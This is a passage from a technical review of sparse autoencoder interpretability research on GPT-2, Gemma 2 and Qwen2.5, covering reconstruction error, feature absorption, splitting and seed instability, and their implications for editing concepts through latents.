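Experiments on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 suggest that the reconstruction error has more structure than random noise. This matters because small random changes mostly have little effect on a model's later layers, so a small error would do little harm if it were random. Part of the error looks like concepts for which the SAE has no latent, and part seems to come from the SAE's own mistakes. Both parts affect the model's predictions, and an SAE can lose information about a concept without any visible drop in performance on an ordinary test set.

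### Whether the error behaves like noise

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, compared SAE errors with random ones in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. For each activation, he picked a random point at the same distance from it as its SAE reconstruction. He then replaced the activation with each in turn and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions using KL divergence. Both replacements have the same squared error, so they would change the predictions equally if only the size of the error mattered. On average, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large for the reconstruction as for the random point, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

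Shrinkage did not explain the gap. Errors building up over many tokens did not explain it either, because the ratio stayed above 2 when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token and measured the prediction there. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a random error of the same size, and many others did far more. The worst tokens looked rare, but he found no correlation between a token's frequency and the size of the gap.

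Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors and may miss important parts of what the model represents. A commenter suggested instead that even a good SAE would fail the test, because its errors lie along directions that the model uses. GPT-2 small has a hidden size of 768, so a random error of length 10 shifts the activation by only about 0.36 along any given direction, and later layers may filter out shifts of that size as interference. If an SAE error of the same length consists of one misjudged concept, it shifts the activation by 10 along that concept's direction.

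Gurnee's comparison also favoured the random points, because they spread evenly in all directions, while real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the random error. At layer 6, these errors did nearly as much harm as SAE errors of the same length. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results. The match was looser at some other layers, for reasons Lee and Heimersheim could not explain.

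In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) gradually moved an activation towards the reconstruction of a different activation and recorded where the model's output began to change sharply. The change came only slightly later than when they moved towards a real activation, and they attribute the delay to some loss of information.

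Against the better baseline, SAE errors look less strange than they first seemed, but they are still about as disruptive as the differences between real activations, which are full of concepts. Squared error can also overstate the disruption. Lee and Heimersheim note that end-to-end SAEs, which are trained on the model's output, tend to have large squared errors that change the predictions little.

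### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error consists of, mainly in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. "Dark matter" is their name for the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained. Their method is to predict the error from the original activation with a linear regression, and to split it into the part that the regression gets right and the rest:

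$$e = x - \hat{x} \qquad e_{\text{linear}} = Bx \qquad e_{\text{nonlinear}} = e - Bx$$

Here $B$ is the square matrix that best predicts the error, and the regression also includes a constant. They recorded about 247,000 activations from the Pile, skipping the first 200 tokens of each passage because early tokens are easier for SAEs to reconstruct. They fitted $B$ on 150,000 of these and tested it on the rest.

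A two-dimensional example shows why this split is informative. Suppose concept A lies along (1, 0) and concept B along (0, 1), and the SAE has a perfect latent for A and none for B. The error is then the second entry of the activation, and a matrix that copies this entry predicts it exactly. Now suppose the SAE also has a latent for B, with a threshold of 0.5. When B has strength 0.4, the latent stays at zero and the error is 0.4, but at strength 0.6 the error is zero. No linear function of the activation rises and then drops like this, so some of the error is nonlinear.

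Across the SAEs that Engels and colleagues tested, $B$ explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error. The share was largest for SAEs with few latents and a low L0. They checked whether $B$ was just undoing shrinkage, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If it were, its predictions would have a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations, but the similarity was about 0.5.

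A linear regression also predicted the squared length of the error, explaining 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in most layers and less near the start and end of the model. This is further evidence that the error contains unlearned concepts. Suppose that concept A is either absent or present at strength 2, and that concept B, at right angles to A, is either absent or present at strength 3. The four possible vectors are (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 3), with squared lengths of 0, 4, 9 and 13. Twice the first entry plus three times the second gives the same numbers. The squared length of a sum of a few concepts at right angles, each with a typical strength, is therefore easy to predict linearly. The regression predicted the squared length of the linear part of the error better than that of the nonlinear part, which suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned concepts.

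Engels and colleagues propose three sources of error. First, some concepts have no latent. Second, the activation may contain a dense component, such as noise or nonlinear structure, which no short list of directions can capture. Third, the SAE introduces errors by giving its latents slightly wrong directions or values. They think the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing concepts and the dense component, while the nonlinear part consists mostly of errors the SAE introduces.

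To test this, they treated an SAE's reconstructions, whose components they knew, as if they were activations. They then added noise that imitated each source of error. Their estimate of the dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise meant to represent it, and the correlation for introduced error was 0.90. The method did not work on sums of random directions. The split therefore reliably measures what a linear map can predict, but is less reliable for identifying where the error came from.

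### What remains as SAEs grow

At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the SAEs became wider at fixed L0. Suppose a narrow SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and $B$ predicts 60 per cent of its error, so the linear part is 0.18 and the nonlinear part is 0.12. A much wider SAE might have an FVU of 0.20, of which $B$ predicts only 40 per cent. The linear part has then fallen to 0.08, but the nonlinear part is still 0.12. At some other layers the nonlinear part shrank a little with width, though those layers have too few SAEs for a firm conclusion.

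For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues chose the SAEs with an L0 near 60 and fitted a curve to their total error:

$$\text{FVU}(M) \approx c + a\,M^{-b}$$

where $M$ is the width and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. As $M$ grows, the second term vanishes and the error approaches $c$. The fitted $c$ was higher than the nonlinear error, so even an extremely wide SAE would apparently leave some linear error as well. This is an extrapolation from SAEs of up to about a million latents. The widest ones may have had too few training tokens for their size, which would make the curve level off too early.

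Engels and colleagues took an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 20 of the 9B model and trained one new SAE on its linear error and another on its nonlinear error. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the other, and scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These differences are modest, and either SAE would do little to repair the reconstruction because it leaves more than half the error unexplained.

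The nonlinear part of the error also affects the model's performance, though it is harder to interpret. Adding either part back to the reconstruction and splicing the result into the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size.

Engels and colleagues kept the decoder directions fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a step-by-step search for the best latents on each token. This lowered the total FVU by 3 to 5 per cent but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs at neighbouring parts of the model predicted at most about 10 per cent of the total error. Raising L0 did reduce the nonlinear error, but it also made more latents active on each token.

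Wider SAEs also tend to have high error on the same text as narrow ones. Multiplying a narrow SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a wider SAE's error on that token well. Someone who wants to edit a behaviour can therefore run a narrow SAE, which takes less compute, on text that shows the behaviour. If the error there is much higher than on ordinary text, a wider SAE will probably reconstruct that text poorly too.

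### Harmful intent in Gemma 2 9B

An average error doesn't show whether an SAE has lost a particular concept. Smith and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this on Gemma 2, using harmful intent as the concept. They trained classifiers at layer 20 of the 9B chat model to tell whether a user was asking for help with something harmful. A prompt counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak that got the model to comply.

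The training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Smith and colleagues made the task harder by adding four jailbreaks and changes that turn a harmful text into a harmless request, such as asking how many words it contains. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 more of the same kind for validation. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets, including prompts that look toxic but are innocent. These used two new jailbreaks and new ways of turning a harmful text into a harmless request, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. To succeed on this second set, a classifier must generalise out of distribution, meaning to prompts unlike those it trained on.

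They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A linear probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on the familiar prompts and about 0.999 on the new ones, so the model's residual stream contains the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

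Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions measure how much of the information in the activations the SAE preserves. The table shows how much worse these probes perform than probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

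A loss of 0.048 lowers the probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.951, so it ranks about 49 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts wrongly, compared with about one before. The loss would be easy to overlook on familiar prompts. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data recovered only about a fifth of the loss on new prompts.

This pattern can arise when several signals agree in the training data. For example, the model might represent both a dangerous topic and the user's wish to act on it, while the reconstruction preserves the topic much better than the wish. The topic alone would separate harmful from harmless prompts in most familiar cases, but it would fail on a request to repeat a dangerous text in capitals, where the user has no wish to act on it. Smith and colleagues did not identify which signals their SAEs lost, so this is only an illustration.

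Probes on the latents also did worse than the linear probe. The best single latent in the original SAEs could not fit even the training prompts, though some latents in fine-tuned SAEs came close to the linear probe in some cases. Probes on five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but still transferred to new ones less well than the linear probe. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs is less able to pick up accidental patterns.

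Smith and colleagues suggest several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. This would seriously limit the use of SAEs to detect or edit such concepts. Alternatively, the concept may be simple, but the SAE may have learned its components badly, or its dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns in the training data as well as it represents the real signal, so that training a probe on a few latents would not favour the signal. They guess that several of these explanations are true at once.

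A linear probe on the reconstruction can use every active latent, so it doesn't need harmful intent to be simple. A perfect SAE would return the original activation, and the probe would lose nothing. Complexity and accidental patterns could therefore explain why a few latents do poorly, but the loss of 0.048 on the reconstruction means the SAE dropped or distorted something. Better SAEs might fix that part of the problem. The study was one of several negative results that led Google DeepMind's team to give SAE research a lower priority.

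### Probing 113 datasets

Harmful intent may be an unrepresentative concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the full version of the work that Subhash and Josh summarised, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 datasets. They trained classifiers, or probes, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. The alternatives used the original activations and included logistic regression (a standard linear classifier), nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

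An SAE always loses some information, so Kantamneni and colleagues did not expect SAE probes to beat other methods when training data was plentiful. They expected meaningful latents to help when the data was too poor to find the right direction from scratch. To test this fairly, they imagined a practitioner who tries every method on a task and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They then compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever does best on the test set.

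With enough balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly because some probes that scored best on the validation data did worse on the test data. Results were no better with 2 to 1,024 training examples, or when positive examples made up 5 to 95 per cent of the data. SAE probes also gave no advantage when up to half the training labels were wrong. For that test, Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, because wrong labels would have made the validation data unreliable too.

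Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks with changed inputs, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. A single latent scored 0.99 on this, but its score fell to 0.64 when they translated the test sentences into French. They then had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

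Irrelevant latents were not the main reason for failures like this. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance and kept only the best one, which raised the score on changed inputs by just 0.024 for "living room". Even the best latent was too narrow. For French sentences, Gemma 2's activations may represent the same concept in other latents or in the reconstruction error, and this experiment does not distinguish between the two.

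SAE probes won on more tasks when they used the whole prompt instead of its last token, but most of that gain disappeared when a competing method used the whole prompt too. On 60 of the tasks, taking each latent's highest value across all tokens raised the share of tasks on which an SAE probe won from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent, while the alternative methods still used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7 per cent when Kantamneni and colleagues added a method that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily.

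These results are less direct evidence of lost information than the probes on reconstructions. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a model's true concepts might help a classifier only a little. The commenter who objected to Subhash and Josh's summary also pointed out that a classifier on the full activation can combine many more weak clues than a probe limited to a few latents. A concept spread across many latents might be fully present in the reconstruction and still be hard to edit.

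Probes did better with SAEs that had a higher L0, while width mattered relatively little. Engels and colleagues likewise found that a higher L0 reduced the nonlinear error, while width left it mostly unchanged at the middle layers. A higher L0 is therefore the more promising first thing to try when an SAE seems to lose a common or broad concept. A wider SAE makes more sense for a rare and specific concept that may have no latent yet.

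### Concepts that are not single directions

So far we have assumed that each concept is a direction. Engels and colleagues note that earlier research found circular features in Mistral and Llama models, and that another study of small recurrent networks found "onion-like" features that do not lie in any linear subspace. They therefore adopt a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some concepts are directions.

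Suppose a model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). An SAE could learn one latent for each day and reconstruct all seven points perfectly with one active latent at a time. FVU would be zero, and a probe would do as well on the reconstruction as on the original activations. But the list of latents would not show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

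Because the days lie on a circle, adding the same vector cannot move every day to the next. Moving the activation from Monday to Tuesday requires adding (−0.38, 0.78), but moving it from Tuesday to Wednesday requires adding (−0.85, 0.19). Replacing the Monday latent with the Tuesday latent works for that pair. Raising the Tuesday latent without lowering the Monday one would put the activation between the two days but 1.8 from the centre, well outside the circle, where the later layers may never have received an input during training.

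Nobody knows how common such features are in Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5. Engels and colleagues found that a linear regression predicts the squared length of Gemma 2's activations almost perfectly, as one would expect if the activations were mostly sums of many one-dimensional concepts. But a handful of circular features would hardly affect this result, and one of them could still be the concept someone wants to edit.

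### Editing a concept the SAE may have missed

A linear probe can show how much of a concept reached the reconstruction. The original activation is the reconstruction plus the error, so for a probe direction $p$,

$$p \cdot x = p \cdot \hat{x} + p \cdot e$$

Suppose the probe's reading averages 4 points higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, with the reconstruction accounting for 2.5 of these points and the error for 1.5. Splicing in the reconstruction would then remove more than a third of this signal before anyone has changed a latent. Adding the error back after the edit prevents that loss, but ablating every relevant latent would then leave the 1.5 points in place. These averages are best computed on several kinds of prompt, since the loss in Smith and colleagues' study was almost invisible on familiar ones.

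If most of the signal is in the reconstruction error, the SAE probably has no usable latent for the concept. Splicing in the reconstruction may then weaken the behaviour even without an edit, so the fair baseline for any edit is the model running on the unedited reconstruction. Otherwise, the effect of splicing could be mistaken for the effect of the edit. A wider SAE, or further training on text where the concept is common, may supply the missing latent. The alternative is to edit along a direction computed from labelled examples, without using the SAE for this concept.

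If the reconstruction error carries the signal only on inputs where the concept is weak, thresholds are a likely cause. The latent exists but stays at zero on those inputs, so ablating it removes the concept only where it is strong. An SAE with a higher L0 is more likely to help than a wider one.

If the signal is present in the reconstruction but no single latent tracks it, the edit has to change several latents together. Those latents need to be tested on every kind of input where the edit should work. For example, ablating the English "living room" latent would have no effect on a French sentence, where that latent is already zero, and testing only in English would miss this.

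None of these studies covers Qwen2.5. Its published SAEs were mostly trained on far fewer tokens per latent than Gemma Scope's, and may well miss more. The tests would be easy to repeat, though. The 150,000 activations that Engels and colleagues used for their regression would take up only about 2 GB for Qwen2.5 7B, and a probe for one concept needs a few thousand labelled prompts at most.

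## Whether each latent stands for one stable concept

Editing a concept through a latent works as intended only if the latent is active wherever the concept is present and changing it changes only that concept. Both conditions often fail. A latent for a general concept can stay at zero on particular words, and an SAE with a different width or random starting weights may have no matching latent. Latents can still be useful for editing, but a label based on a few top examples is a poor guide to which cases of the concept an edit will miss.

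### Splitting in wider SAEs

Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one. Gemma Scope's SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents are suited to studying this because every width uses the same set of penalties. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 50, Lieberum and colleagues found that most latents were active less often in wider SAEs.

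Some of that drop occurs simply because wider dictionaries have more latents. If 50 latents are active per token, the average latent is active on one token in 328 at the narrowest width and one in about 10,500 at the widest. The average would fall this way whether the extra latents represented new concepts or subdivided old ones, so frequency alone isn't enough to tell which they do.

Latents can also combine concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE with one latent for each of the nine combinations uses only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Suppressing "blue" takes one ablation in the small SAE but three in the larger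 one, each of which also removes a shape.

Even the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs split some concepts across several latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the letter L at layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens starting with "l" and one for tokens starting with "L". Ablating only the lowercase latent would therefore miss "London". Using both latents instead of one raised a classifier's F1 score by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases detected.)

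### Absorption in the first-letter experiments

Splitting is manageable if the user can find all the resulting latents. Absorption is harder to notice because the general latent still seems to work, failing only in scattered cases. Chanin and colleagues studied absorption by giving the base Gemma 2 2B model a few worked examples and then asking it for the first letter of a word. They trained linear probes to detect the letter in the residual stream at the word itself. For each probe, they then looked for the latent with the most similar encoder row.

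In a layer 3 SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", even though the probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activates instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085, the "short" latent, has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream. On "short", ablating latent 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085 before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 had therefore replaced latent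 6510 as the source of the model's information that the word starts with S.

### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Suppose that 20 tokens in a text start with S, and five of these are "short".

| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Absorption | 15 | 5 | 20 |

Both versions can reconstruct the text equally well, because in the second the "short" latent also adds the "starts with S" direction. With Gemma Scope's penalty of $\lambda$ per active latent, absorption lowers the total penalty by $5\lambda$ without increasing the squared error.

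Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this for the L1 penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta w$ | $s$ |
| "Short" | $w$ | $w + \delta s$ |

On the word "short", the activation is $s + w$. The general latent then has the value $1 - \delta$ and the specific latent has the value 1, so the reconstruction is

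$$(1 - \delta)\,s + (w + \delta s) = s + w$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the sum of the latents' values falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore increases $\delta$.

Absorption can also be partial. In an experiment on artificial data, Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary slightly. When both concepts had strength 1, the general latent had an activation of 0.22 and the specific latent 1.27. Ablating the general latent would remove only about a fifth of the general concept, because the rest comes from the specific latent. When the general concept had strength 0.75, the general latent was inactive.

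Absorption can occur even when the specific concept doesn't always imply the general one. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5 per cent of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on inputs that contained both. BatchTopK SAEs also showed clear absorption, although they have no sparsity penalty. They can use only a limited number of active latents, and absorption frees one of them for something else.

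### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues count a token as a case of absorption if the probe identifies its first letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and ablating one other latent has a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. That latent must also point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

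They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents and SAEs they trained on the first eight layers of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, a predecessor of the smallest Qwen2.5 model. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate was higher in wider SAEs and at lower L0, showed no obvious trend across layers, and varied widely between letters. The measured rate is probably too low, since it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb the feature together. The measurements also stop at layer 17, because after that Gemma 2 2B has already moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word have little effect.

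Raising L0 only partly fixes this. The first-letter latents had high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. The best L0 also depended on the letter, and was the lowest available for a rare letter such as Z but around 30 to 50 for some others.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name the wrong letter. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and raised the latent for a random new letter to its average value on words that start with that letter. At layers 7 to 9, the best SAEs could shift much of the model's prediction to the new letter. SAEs with 16,384 latents worked better than those with 65,536, and an L0 of 75 to 150 worked best. These results are averages, and the effect varied widely between words, with some edits working completely and others having no effect.

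Absorption would produce this pattern, though the experiment does not show that it caused the failed edits. On "short", setting latent 6510 to zero changes nothing because it is already zero. Raising the latent for D adds a "starts with D" signal, but latent 1085 still supplies the "starts with S" signal. Ablating latent 1085 would remove that signal, but probably also much of what the model represents about the word "short".

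The width of the SAE can therefore affect whether an edit misses a word. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent is active on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". The corresponding latent in an SAE with 1,000 latents is inactive on "Lily", which has its own latent. Ablating the "female words" latent would affect "Lily" in the narrower SAE but not in the wider one.

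### What Matryoshka SAEs gain and cost

Matryoshka training discourages absorption because it also scores reconstructions made with only the earliest latents. Suppose that "starts with S" is among the first 128 latents and "short" comes later. On the word "short", the 128-latent reconstruction has a squared error of 1 if the general latent is active, since only the $w$ part is missing. If the later latent has absorbed the general one, both parts are missing and the error is 2. Absorption then helps only if the benefit of using one fewer active latent outweighs this extra error. With fixed group sizes, the extra error does not arise for two latents in the same group, because every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other.

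*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40. The Matryoshka SAEs had significantly lower absorption rates, and their decoder directions were less similar to one another, which suggests that fewer latents combined several concepts. As in SAEBench, they also did better at detecting labelled concepts with a few latents and at erasing chosen concepts, but they reconstructed activations slightly less accurately. As width increased, their performance on these tasks often held steady or improved, while other designs got worse.

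Training also took somewhat longer. SAEBench is only partly independent support, because it shares two authors with the Matryoshka paper and both sets of results come from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin's Matryoshka SAE for Qwen2.5 7B may have less absorption than Arditi's BatchTopK SAEs for the same model, but this still needs testing.

### Whether there is a canonical set of latents

Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find a canonical list of a model's concepts. They call a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that none of its units breaks down into smaller ones. The widest SAEs might eventually contain such a list if wider SAEs only corrected the faults of narrower ones.

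"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests SAEs for completeness by adding latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one, one at a time, a method it calls stitching. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent has added information that the narrower SAE lacked. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. The experiments used eight ReLU SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

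Latents whose decoder directions had no close match in the narrow SAE tended to lower the error. For GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no match with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in the SAE half as wide. One of these was a latent for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold was 0.4, and the wider SAE again contained both new latents and variations on old ones. Widening an SAE therefore adds new concepts as well as subdividing existing ones. An edit may need the wider SAE to target a rare concept and the narrower one to target a broad concept with a single latent.

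Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE described each latent's direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o mini was given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked to pick that latent from five options. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

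The meta-SAE results are suggestive, but they cover only GPT-2, and the meta-SAE left about 45 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. The meta-SAE is also an SAE of a chosen width, so its units may not be atomic either. The decomposition suggests that editing a latent could have side effects. For example, raising the Einstein latent might also push the model towards German or words that start with E.

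### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If SAEs learned a unique set of concepts, those trained from different seeds would have the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs on an MLP of Pythia-160M using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the seed. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder rows and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 32,768 latents, 42 per cent were shared. In SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

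Training more SAEs continued to produce new latents. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had poor explanations, but some had good ones. For example, the explanation for a latent that represented abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, although the latent's nearest counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A latent with a clear label may therefore not appear in another run.

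Leask and colleagues had found much better agreement, with 94 per cent of latents matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. Their SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU than for TopK. In their experiments, overlap also fell as SAEs became wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured recurrence for each latent separately, using 96 TopK SAEs for the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and trained on a billion tokens. They call a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contain a similar decoder direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent do. They also compared several SAE designs:

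| SAE type | L0 | FVU | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.167 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.138 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.108 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.108 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.116 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE was the most stable but had the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU, the design that Gemma Scope uses, had fewer unstable latents than TopK at a similar L0 and nearly the same reconstruction error. More training reduced instability, but about 8 per cent of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

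The latents that recur also affect the model more. Gerasimov and colleagues ablated random groups of stable latents and groups of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Ablating the unstable groups still had much less effect on both the reconstruction and the model's next-token loss. Substrings were mentioned in 38.9 per cent of explanations of unstable latents, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable ones. Stable latents more often represented phrases or broader groups of meaning.

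As a group, unstable latents occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE divides that region along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 concepts had ordinary directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. SAEs with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

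A two-dimensional example shows what this does to an edit. Suppose the concept to remove has direction (1, 0), and one SAE has a latent with exactly that direction. Ablating it removes the whole concept. An SAE from another seed might instead use latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8), active at 0.8 and 0.6. Weighted by these activations, the directions also sum to (1, 0), so the reconstruction is just as good. Ablating only the closer match, (0.8, 0.6), leaves (0.36, −0.48). This keeps 36% of the concept and adds a component of −0.48 along the second axis. Ablating both latents would remove the whole concept.

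Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so the collection cannot fully show how much seeds matter for Gemma 2. Agreement between two of these SAEs may partly reflect their shared seed. Arditi's Qwen2.5 SAEs are wide, use BatchTopK and were trained briefly, and all three properties suggest that relatively few of their latents would recur in another training run. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that Matryoshka training does not ensure that the same latents recur across training runs or levels of sparsity.

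### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues accept that SAEs can be useful even if their latents are not canonical, and advise trying several widths on the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise describe an SAE's latents as a practical way of dividing the activation space. This is a good defence of using SAEs for editing, because if ablating a group of latents reliably stops a behaviour and changes nothing else, it doesn't matter that another SAE would divide the same directions differently.

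The reply is weaker when someone draws a conclusion from what an SAE lacks. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's concepts and so confirm, for example, that it will never lie. The absence of a "deception" latent would be poor evidence of that if a wider SAE, or an SAE trained with a different seed, might contain one.

An editor can look for absorption by calculating how much of a probe's signal comes from each active latent, which Chanin and colleagues suggest as an alternative to ablation. For a probe direction $p$, the share from latent $i$ is

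$$\frac{f_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

Suppose the main latent supplies 60 per cent of the signal on most positive examples but none on some others, where another latent supplies 55 per cent. The edit then has to include both latents or leave those other examples unedited. This calculation works at any layer and needs no special prompts, so it is easy to apply to Qwen2.5.

Testing for seed dependence requires a second SAE. Someone who has stored activations from Qwen2.5 to train the first can reuse them to train another with a new seed, then repeat the edit with the closest matching latents. If the result changes, the edit depends on how one particular SAE divided the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief further training, the new SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary ones.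 This method requires several training runs, which is more realistic for a small Qwen2.5 model than for Gemma 2 9B.

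## Finding the latents behind a behaviour

The latents whose activity best predicts a behaviour are often not the ones that change it when edited. Most selection methods look for latents that are active when the behaviour occurs, which is a good way to find candidates but weak evidence of what an edit will do. The methods below are ordered roughly by how much compute they need.

| Method | What it needs | Main cost |
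|---|---|---|
| Searching labels | published labels | a few minutes of reading |
| Contrasting prompts | text with and without the behaviour | one run of the model per text |
| Gradient attribution | prompts and a numerical measure of the behaviour | one forward and one backward pass per prompt |
| Output score | one neutral prompt | one run per latent |
| Matching to labelled data | thousands of tagged texts | one run per text, then steering tests |

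### Searching labels

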